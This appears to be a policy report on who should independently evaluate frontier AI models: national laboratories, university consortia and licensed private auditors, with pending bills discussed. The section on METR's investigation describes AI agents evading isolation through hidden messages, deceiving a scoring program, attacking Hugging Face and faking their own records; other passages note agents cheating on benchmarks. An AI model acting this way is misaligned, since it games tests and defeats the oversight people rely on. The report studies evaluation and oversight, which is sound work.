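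Since laboratory staff aren't federal employees, their employers can pay more than the federal pay scale allows. The government reviews contractors' pay and limits how much of any one salary it will reimburse. That limit was $646,000 in 2024, more than three times the top of the General Schedule, though few laboratory scientists earn close to it. A laboratory could still make a better offer than NIST to a researcher willing to work for the public.

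### What the laboratories could add to AI testing

The case for using these laboratories is clearest when testing what models know about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. Only evaluators with clearances can check a model's answers against this information, and the NIST center has to borrow those evaluators through the TRAINS taskforce.

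The laboratories can also test what people do with a model's advice. In biology, for example, a beginner may understand the instructions for an experiment and still fail to carry it out.

The national laboratories' supercomputers would help AI evaluators less than their size suggests. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, but the government built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and evaluators would have to compete for time on it. Developers would also have to put their models on the laboratory's machines, and many would resist for fear of theft.

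Secure sites could make dangerous tests safer. If the isolation holds, an AI agent on a network with no outside connection can't attack a real company the way OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But some tests require realistic websites and online tools, which the laboratory would have to copy.

### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

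After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA couldn't give Anthropic its nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and then generated hundreds of artificial prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and they repeated the process to make it more accurate.

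Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a preliminary test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% of labels wrong ÷ 5.2% of harmful prompts missed ≈ 73%.

Real traffic is very different from the test, because almost nobody asks Claude how to build a nuclear weapon. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. At the usual 95% confidence limit, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to nearly 4% of harmless conversations, which would mean many false alarms in a popular product.

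When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of its real traffic, it raised some false alarms, flagging conversations about news from the Middle East that had nothing to do with building weapons. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running.

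Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the safeguard "security theater", arguing that a classifier to protect nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never learned any. Her doubt is reasonable, but a model might still help a weapons builder by explaining and combining public information. NNSA's testers are well placed to know whether Claude can do this, but Anthropic's account doesn't include their findings, so outsiders can't settle the question.

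The project shows that a developer and a weapons agency can exchange useful knowledge without revealing their secrets. It is weaker evidence that the agency would be an independent evaluator. Anthropic wrote the test prompts, built the classifier and published the results, and NNSA acted more as a partner than an auditor.

### A biology test with ten beginners

Los Alamos National Laboratory published much more about its work with OpenAI. When it announced the project in 2024, it planned to study whether GPT-4o could help experts perform and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks. In early trials, volunteers found the version with voice and video distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model that could also search the internet for long periods.

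In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten laboratory employees to insert a gene into harmless *E. coli* bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. None of the volunteers had done this kind of work before. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. Experts gave hints to people who got stuck.

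| Result | ChatGPT group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Produced proinsulin, confirmed by a chemical test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The difference on the first attempt looks large but could easily be due to chance. If the same four people would have finished with or without ChatGPT, 66 of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten volunteers for the ChatGPT group, or 26%, would still put at least three of those four in it. The hints make the results even harder to interpret because they may have helped some volunteers more than others.

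Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result. Los Alamos National Laboratory's publicity, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was less careful. It claimed that the findings showed ways AI can improve beginners' skills, without mentioning how few people took part. Because the researchers published each volunteer's results, readers can check both the publicity and the paper. The paper's text, for example, says that one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, but its table shows two.

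Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research program, but it depended on OpenAI for the models and some technical help.

These experiments are too slow to run before every release. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that one takes weeks to months, including the time to design the task and get ethical approval. By the time their paper appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5. The researchers recommend running a few large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people. Evaluators could then turn those findings into quicker tests for new models. This work would be a good use of a public laboratory, which can support expensive research that takes longer than a product launch.

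### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Both collaborations were voluntary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would require developers to take part in an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law to approve it.

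A developer would have to hand over, on request, any information the program needed. This could include a model's code, weights and training data, and details of how the company built it. That is more than most outside evaluators get now. The duty could also apply before a model is finished, because the bill counts a company as a developer if it has taken steps to start training one.

A company that refused could not release its model and would have to pay at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $365 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026, so the ban on release would probably worry a large developer more. But the bill gives the department no power to block a model because of its test results, so a developer that complied with every request could release its model even if the tests went badly.

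The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run classified tests, including attacks at least as sophisticated as those expected from real criminals. They would look for signs that a model could help foreign enemies, threaten critical infrastructure, deceive its operators or escape their control. The bill defines loss of control to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary chatbot error could qualify. The department would need a narrower definition for its tests to be useful.

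Within 360 days, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the test results, and suggest any changes in oversight or funding that a permanent system needed, such as a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill therefore treats the Department of Energy as a temporary home for the evaluator while Congress learns what a permanent one should do.

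The bill provides no new money, however, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. Without an appropriation, the laboratories would have to take people and computing time from other work. They could miss the 90-day deadline or meet it with a program too small to test every covered model. The *Review* also argues that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines would amount to regulation, even though the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power.

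Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Senate to vote on this bill in September 2026. They wrote to congressional leaders after AI agents broke into outside systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), which links to the bill's text. A June copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no progress since the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Near the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the elections.

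Hawley separately proposed that month making companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the proposal as a plan for future legislation, so it does not replace the evaluation bill. Like the other pending AI bills, the evaluation bill will expire in January unless it becomes law first.

### Secrecy and a national-security mission

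The bill would require the department to report to developers and Congress, but not to the public. If a laboratory found that a popular model gave serious help to weapons builders, the people using it might never know. Some details should stay secret, because a report that listed the dangerous questions a model answered well could guide criminals. But Congress could still require a public version of the report that named the model, described the type of test and stated whether the developer had fixed the problem.

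The Los Alamos study shows that some sensitive research can be public from the start. Its volunteers used harmless bacteria to practice skills that a criminal might also need. This approach works less well for nuclear weapons, where even a safe substitute could reveal which steps are hard.

A laboratory built around national security may also pay little attention to other harms. The bill tries to prevent this by including threats to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market among the incidents the program must study. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) gave these concerns almost as much prominence as national security. But weapons physicists have no special ability to detect discrimination in hiring software. The department could hire specialists in such harms, but they would be working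 far from its main mission and might struggle to get money or attention. It would make more sense for the laboratories to test weapons risks and for another evaluator to study consumer and civil-rights harms.

### A partner and customer of the companies it would test

The department relies on AI developers for its own work. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. That December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up science with AI. Livermore uses Claude for research on nuclear deterrence, energy and the climate, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*.

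Transformer mentions the department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies as one of its strengths as a possible home for the NIST center. The agreement also creates a conflict of interest, because officials who have promised faster discoveries with a company's model have a reason not to call that model dangerous. The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs wouldn't solve this, since they apply to the contractor, not the sponsoring department.

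Being a customer has some benefits. Scientists who use a model every day may notice faults that a short evaluation misses, and a large buyer can ask for changes. The department could keep these benefits while limiting the conflict by separating the evaluators from the officials who buy AI products. It could also bar a laboratory from testing a model central to one of its own projects.

The department's relationship with a company can also turn hostile. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it without restrictions. The department responded by reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of the company's products, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). NNSA did not make clear in its statement whether the joint nuclear work would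 continue. Some federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could still use Claude, according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026).

A federal judge later blocked the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The dispute still showed that a president could easily disrupt a laboratory's work with a developer, even though he can't dismiss the laboratory's scientists. A law establishing an evaluation program should state that testing a product doesn't count as buying or using it. Otherwise, an order against a company could stop the government from examining that company's most dangerous models.

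### Advice without a decision

Federal contractors may advise the government, but only officials may make certain decisions, such as whether to grant a license. If Congress wanted unsafe models blocked, it would need to give that power to the energy secretary or another official. Testers would then not have to weigh the economic cost of delaying a product, but officials could ignore them, as they largely ignored the NIST center in the summer of 2026.

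The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make it somewhat harder to suppress a finding, since the secretary would have to summarize the test results for Congress in the first plan and update that plan at least once a year. But a company could release a model the day after it failed a test, and Congress might not read about the failure until months later.

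## University consortia

Universities already manage some federally funded laboratories, and academics also test AI models on their own initiative, usually through the same services that customers use. People who want to build on this work often call for a "consortium", which can mean three different arrangements. A *convening body* brings universities, companies and officials together to discuss methods and draft standards. In a *shared research program*, academics at several universities do studies together, mostly on short-term grants. In a *managed facility*, one or more universities oversee permanent staff and equipment under a long-term agreement with the government.

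### The NIST consortium

NIST's AI consortium, which began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, convenes more than 280 organizations. Its members include nonprofits, state governments, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and added promoting American AI to its aims. FedScoop described the change as continuing a trend away from safety.

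The consortium has few visible results from its first two years. In its May announcement, NIST credited it with laying a foundation for AI measurement but named no finished standard, test or evaluation. Members may still have contributed to guidance that NIST published under its own name.

The consortium still exists, but it is hard to tell how active it is. The official notice from NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing" in May. Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped. Six task groups were to do the work, including one that would write preliminary drafts of testing standards and one on chemical and biological security that NIST was restarting.

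Even a busy consortium of this kind would not be an evaluator, since NIST doesn't use it to evaluate commercial products. Members also sign an agreement that prescribes the exact wording they may use about the consortium in public, and NIST asks to review their opinion articles before publication. A university could help write useful standards through the consortium, but it would have to test models somewhere else.

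### UCAR and CERT

The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado is a managed facility. Fourteen universities formed the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR) at the end of the 1950s, partly because no single university could afford the computers and aircraft the research needed. UCAR now has more than 120 member universities and runs the center for the National Science Foundation under renewable agreements. The center is an FFRDC. It employs career scientists and engineers and maintains weather and climate models that researchers across the country use. An AI facility could maintain cyber ranges, private tests and secure computers in the same way.

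University management didn't protect the center from politics. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the foundation would break up the center and called it one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". An AI facility that published an unwelcome report could face a similar threat, because one government sponsor would pay for most of its work.

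The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon involves only one university, but its work is closer to AI evaluation. The Pentagon's research agency set it up in November 1988, within weeks of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers. The center belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, another FFRDC. People who find a flaw in software can report it to the center, which contacts the affected companies and helps them coordinate a fix. It can't order companies to fix flaws, but it normally publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix is ready, which gives companies a good reason to respond.

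This deadline would be harder to apply to AI. A software company can often repair faulty code within weeks. But a trick that makes a model give dangerous biological advice may work on several companies' models and have no complete fix, so publishing it could help criminals.

CERT's parent institute has also shown how a government contract can damage trust. The Defense Department funded its researchers to study ways to identify users of Tor, an anonymity network. A federal judge confirmed in 2016 that the FBI had obtained information from that research by subpoena. Developers might worry that investigators would get an AI facility's records in the same way.

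### What academic evaluators have found

Academics have done most of their AI testing with far less money than these facilities have. Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Percy Liang and colleagues published in November 2022, compared 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions. Developers had previously tested the average model on only about 18% of HELM's core tasks. The Stanford team tested the models on nearly all of them, and measured bias, fairness and other qualities as well as accuracy.

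The project spent about $38,000 on commercial models and used roughly 19,500 hours of processor time on the other models. An Anthropic model ranked among the three most accurate, even though another model tested was ten times as large. The team had to leave out PaLM, Google's most powerful model at the time, because outsiders had no access to it.

HELM mostly tested single answers, while an agent can take hundreds of steps and use other software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The Princeton-based project made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000 and cut the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of cloud machines at once. Giving models more time to reason did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

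The team then used AI software to search its recordings of the agents' actions. Some agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The team also found that one agent's instructions, which came with an official test, contained examples from that test, and it discarded those results.

A flawed test can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied a test in which an agent must follow an airline's rules while dealing with a simulated customer. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Their score was the estimated share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since half the tasks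 were flawed, the agents' average on those tasks must have been close to zero:

2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%.

The corrected score may be slightly too high, because the researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and could have missed errors that made other tasks too easy. But they later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems, which is good evidence that the problems are real.

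Their recordings also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for something the rules forbade, such as an improper refund, even though the two models scored about the same.

Later in 2026, the Princeton group reviewed the field with researchers from Stanford, Brookings and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their review, *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues), warns that an agent may do well in the laboratory without helping people in practice. It cites a METR trial in which programmers took longer when they used AI tools.

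Academics are trying to make their tests more realistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) introduces CRUX, a project to test agents regularly on long, messy, real-world tasks. Such tests are hard to standardize, and the paper acknowledges that critics can easily dismiss them as unscientific. Brookings, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley also run a joint series of meetings and publications on measuring agents, described in Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*. Both are shared research programs, and neither has a duty to test the next important model.

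### Money, students and clearances

Testing has become much more expensive for academics. HELM and the Princeton leaderboard spent similar amounts on commercial models and computing, but HELM covered 30 models and the leaderboard nine. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing test because they estimated it would cost $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. Chen and colleagues report that by 2026 several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on ExploitBench, one of the tests the NIST center used on GLM-5.2.

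Some of the support comes from the companies being tested. OpenAI gave the Princeton leaderboard free credits to evaluate OpenAI models, much as developers give METR free tokens. This doesn't mean the results were biased, and the team published its recordings so that others could check.

The leaderboard's other funders were Princeton, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many self-described independent evaluators developed with money from the effective altruism movement, whose main funders include Open Philanthropy. Putting an evaluator at a university doesn't solve this problem if the same donors pay for it.

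Public computing could make university consortia less dependent on companies and donors. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give academics time on government supercomputers and access to donated commercial services. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a full version. The supercomputers are useful for studying open-weight models but not closed ones, because developers keep the weights of closed models private.

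The pilot relied on company gifts for access to closed models, including up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on subjects such as safety and evaluation. A public fund that bought access at normal prices would give developers less influence.

Doctoral students do much of the testing, but they need original publications to graduate, and repeating an old test on a new model rarely produces one. They also leave after a few years. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. That makes the revolving door a concern at universities too. A managed facility could reduce turnover by hiring permanent engineers to maintain the tests.

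Academic papers can also arrive too late to affect a release. Kirgis and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but by the time their paper appeared in May 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Peer review usually adds months, although computer scientists tend to post their papers online first.

Clearances are another obstacle. Many campuses don't allow classified research, and temporary visa holders earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. Universities can do classified work in separate secure laboratories, as MIT does at Lincoln Laboratory, but most students and professors can't work there.

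### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test public products may break the companies' terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, but researchers have to try to bypass those measures to test them. A company can sue the researcher or, more easily, close the account. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce images from well-known films.

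*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Universities or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't protect only friendly researchers. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop organized by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence supported such protections, according to *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024).

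The promise about accounts may matter more than the one about lawsuits. That same month, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure program at each developer, and a center that would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, much as CERT does for software. The center would be useful because a method that defeats one model often works on others. A university could run it without special access to unreleased models.

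Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the scope remained unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for methods that defeat its safeguards across many subjects, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that defeated its biological safeguards. But the companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI's participants had to sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programs for companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt.

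These steps leave a lot to each company's discretion. Chen and colleagues still list fear of retaliation among the problems that independent evaluators face. Congress could turn the promises into law, but that would protect only people who already had access to a model and wouldn't help evaluators examine one before release.

### How far openness makes universities trustworthy

The argument that universities are the most trustworthy evaluators is that academics can usually publish their methods and data, and that many groups can study the same question without one another's permission. Chen and colleagues argue that a result is more credible when evaluators with different approaches agree, and that disagreement can reveal a vague definition or a limitation. Two teams found many of the same errors in the airline test, which a company had built, and this supports their view.

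Openness is less helpful when it exposes the test. The Princeton team recorded eight cases in which agents found the answers to a web-research test online. Universities could keep their questions private, as METR does, but that would make the questions harder for other researchers to check.

Different research groups' evaluations may also be less independent of one another than they appear, because many groups test models through the same companies' services and use those companies' models to analyze the results. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges, though people checked the tasks that the judges flagged. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind a service without notice, so two teams could unknowingly test different systems. Developers now release summaries of models' reasoning instead of the original traces, which limits every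 outside group in the same way.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The study didn't show that the money changed the faculty's findings. But a consortium of leading departments would still need strict rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest, and it might have to exclude some of the people best qualified to do the evaluations.

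Universities are therefore easiest to trust when they study methods and public products, because outsiders can repeat their work. Their findings on unreleased models have a weaker claim to trust, because no university can demand a model that a company wants to withhold. New York's program at Binghamton has the same weakness. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and outside evaluators.

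Congress could give a university-run facility a legal right to test models before release, but the facility would then lose some of its openness. Developers would insist on confidentiality, and research with limits on publication can lose an exemption from export controls that lets foreign students take part freely. The facility would need vetted staff and secure rooms like those of a national laboratory. To remain useful to other academics, it would also need a contract that let it publish its methods and conclusions by a fixed deadline, even if the developer and the government sponsor objected.

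## Private auditors licensed, paid or assigned by a public body

Much of the AI legislation of 2026 leaves testing to private organizations and has the government supervise them. Private evaluators can hire and set salaries more freely than federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors this approach, argues that it makes use of private specialists' expertise and greater capacity. The Commerce Department would only set licensing criteria and step in when a catastrophe was imminent.

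Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification, argues in a statement that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants competing verifiers to keep improving their tests so that Congress doesn't have to write one method into law. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about government after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and wants Congress to ensure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors.

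Using private auditors would make politicians' influence over the tests less direct. But a president who can influence a government laboratory's findings can also influence which auditors an official licenses.

### METR and the Hugging Face attack

Today's private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly nonprofit. METR's work on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that such a group can find out a lot but depends heavily on the developer.

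According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

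The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through a known flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents working on these discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They soon worked out how to generate the codes that proved success. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their transcripts to see how they had got the codes, so they organized large projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. It seems the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked more than to steal the answers.

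The investigators also found that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Auditors who rely on transcripts could therefore be misled.

An outsider with ordinary access to OpenAI's products could not have learned any of this. But OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. Redwood Research notes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Both were out of scope. OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes were also excluded, so readers can't learn from the report whether the company should have noticed the attack sooner.

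OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The value of those credits alone is within Brundage and colleagues' estimated range for the total cost of a limited audit. Free access is not necessarily improper. Fortune (2026) reports that, under the European code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access.

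A footnote in the report is the best evidence of how dependence on access affects an evaluator. METR admits there that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't remove the pressure to preserve access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators tell her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

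### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act would give some private auditors a legal right of access. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has been rewriting it since the elections, but the July text is still the most detailed federal plan for private auditing.

The bill provides for two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it was following its own safety plan. This auditor would need relevant experience but no license. The largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. A company would be in this group if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Under the text of the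 U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the licensed audits would work as follows:

1. The commerce secretary appoints an under secretary for AI security, who has 180 days to write the licensing rules.
2. An organization applies with a plan describing its tests and methods. The under secretary licenses it after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
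3. The developer hires a licensed organization and gives it the unredacted records, systems and staff access it reasonably needs.
4. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
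6. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day. This process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would be more orderly than the White House struggle over Anthropic's models, though officials might still turn to export controls.

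Sending the report to the government and the company at the same time improves on METR's arrangement with OpenAI, because the company couldn't soften the findings before the government saw them. The under secretary could also review excessive redactions and order a second assessment to check the first.

But the developer would still choose its verifier. Only the bill's section on yearly audits forbids tying an auditor's pay to its findings. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves such matters to future rules on conflicts of interest. Even a fixed fee wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient verifier next time.

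The bill also limits the consequences of a bad finding. A developer that ignored a report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but one that responded promptly and rejected the advice might not be fined unless the under secretary's rules required it to act.

The bill's rules on revoking licenses are better designed. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, though some might protect themselves with long lists of minor warnings.

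The standard that verifiers must apply is less satisfactory. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deciding how much medical progress would justify a small chance of such an event is a political judgment, and the bill gives it to a private company. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a neater division, in which the government sets the safety outcomes and the verifiers check whether developers achieve them. The under secretary could move closer to that division by setting numerical limits for particular dangers.

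It is also unclear whether anyone can make this judgment reliably, even with a license. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the exact settings of the test.

Licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors have a reasonable case for some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt a small auditor and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But the immunity would remove one of the few penalties for careless work, so the under secretary's supervision would matter more.

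If the under secretary took all 180 days to write the rules and issued the first license immediately afterward, developers would have another year to hire a verifier, so that supervision might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### State laws in California and Illinois

California has laws on AI auditors, though it doesn't require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Under one of them, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from January 2029. The main effect of registration is that the public can see who the auditors are. Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their judgment. For 12 months, they also can't assign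 a former employee of the developer to audit something that person was responsible for.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. Developers have a reason to hire them because, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't specify how much weight a court should give the audit. A developer that buys an audit mainly for protection in court has no reason to choose a demanding auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

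In both tiers, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The state can remove an auditor from the registry, refer it for prosecution or withdraw its credential. After a bad finding, the auditor's report must recommend fixes, but neither law lets the auditor impose them.

On September 18 Newsom ordered the state to speed up this work. The application rules for the credential are due by May 1, 2027, and the registry by the end of that year. He also asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether to place auditors inside frontier companies, have them verify the companies' risk assessments, and require a government-verified "kill switch".

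Californians disagree more about whether to make testing compulsory than about whether it is useful. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that without a requirement, companies might test their models for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organizations tend to do the minimum when an audit is only a legal duty. Both are probably right. In Gujarat, a legal duty to hire auditors was not enough to produce honest audits.

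The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's frontier-safety law, SB 315, among the statutes that the Frontier Act was meant to displace, along with New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, an earlier transparency law. The Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. California's newer laws might partly remain in force because they mainly regulate the auditors.

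### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The White House accord of September 29 is much weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls worked, and an independent board committee would oversee the response to any problems.

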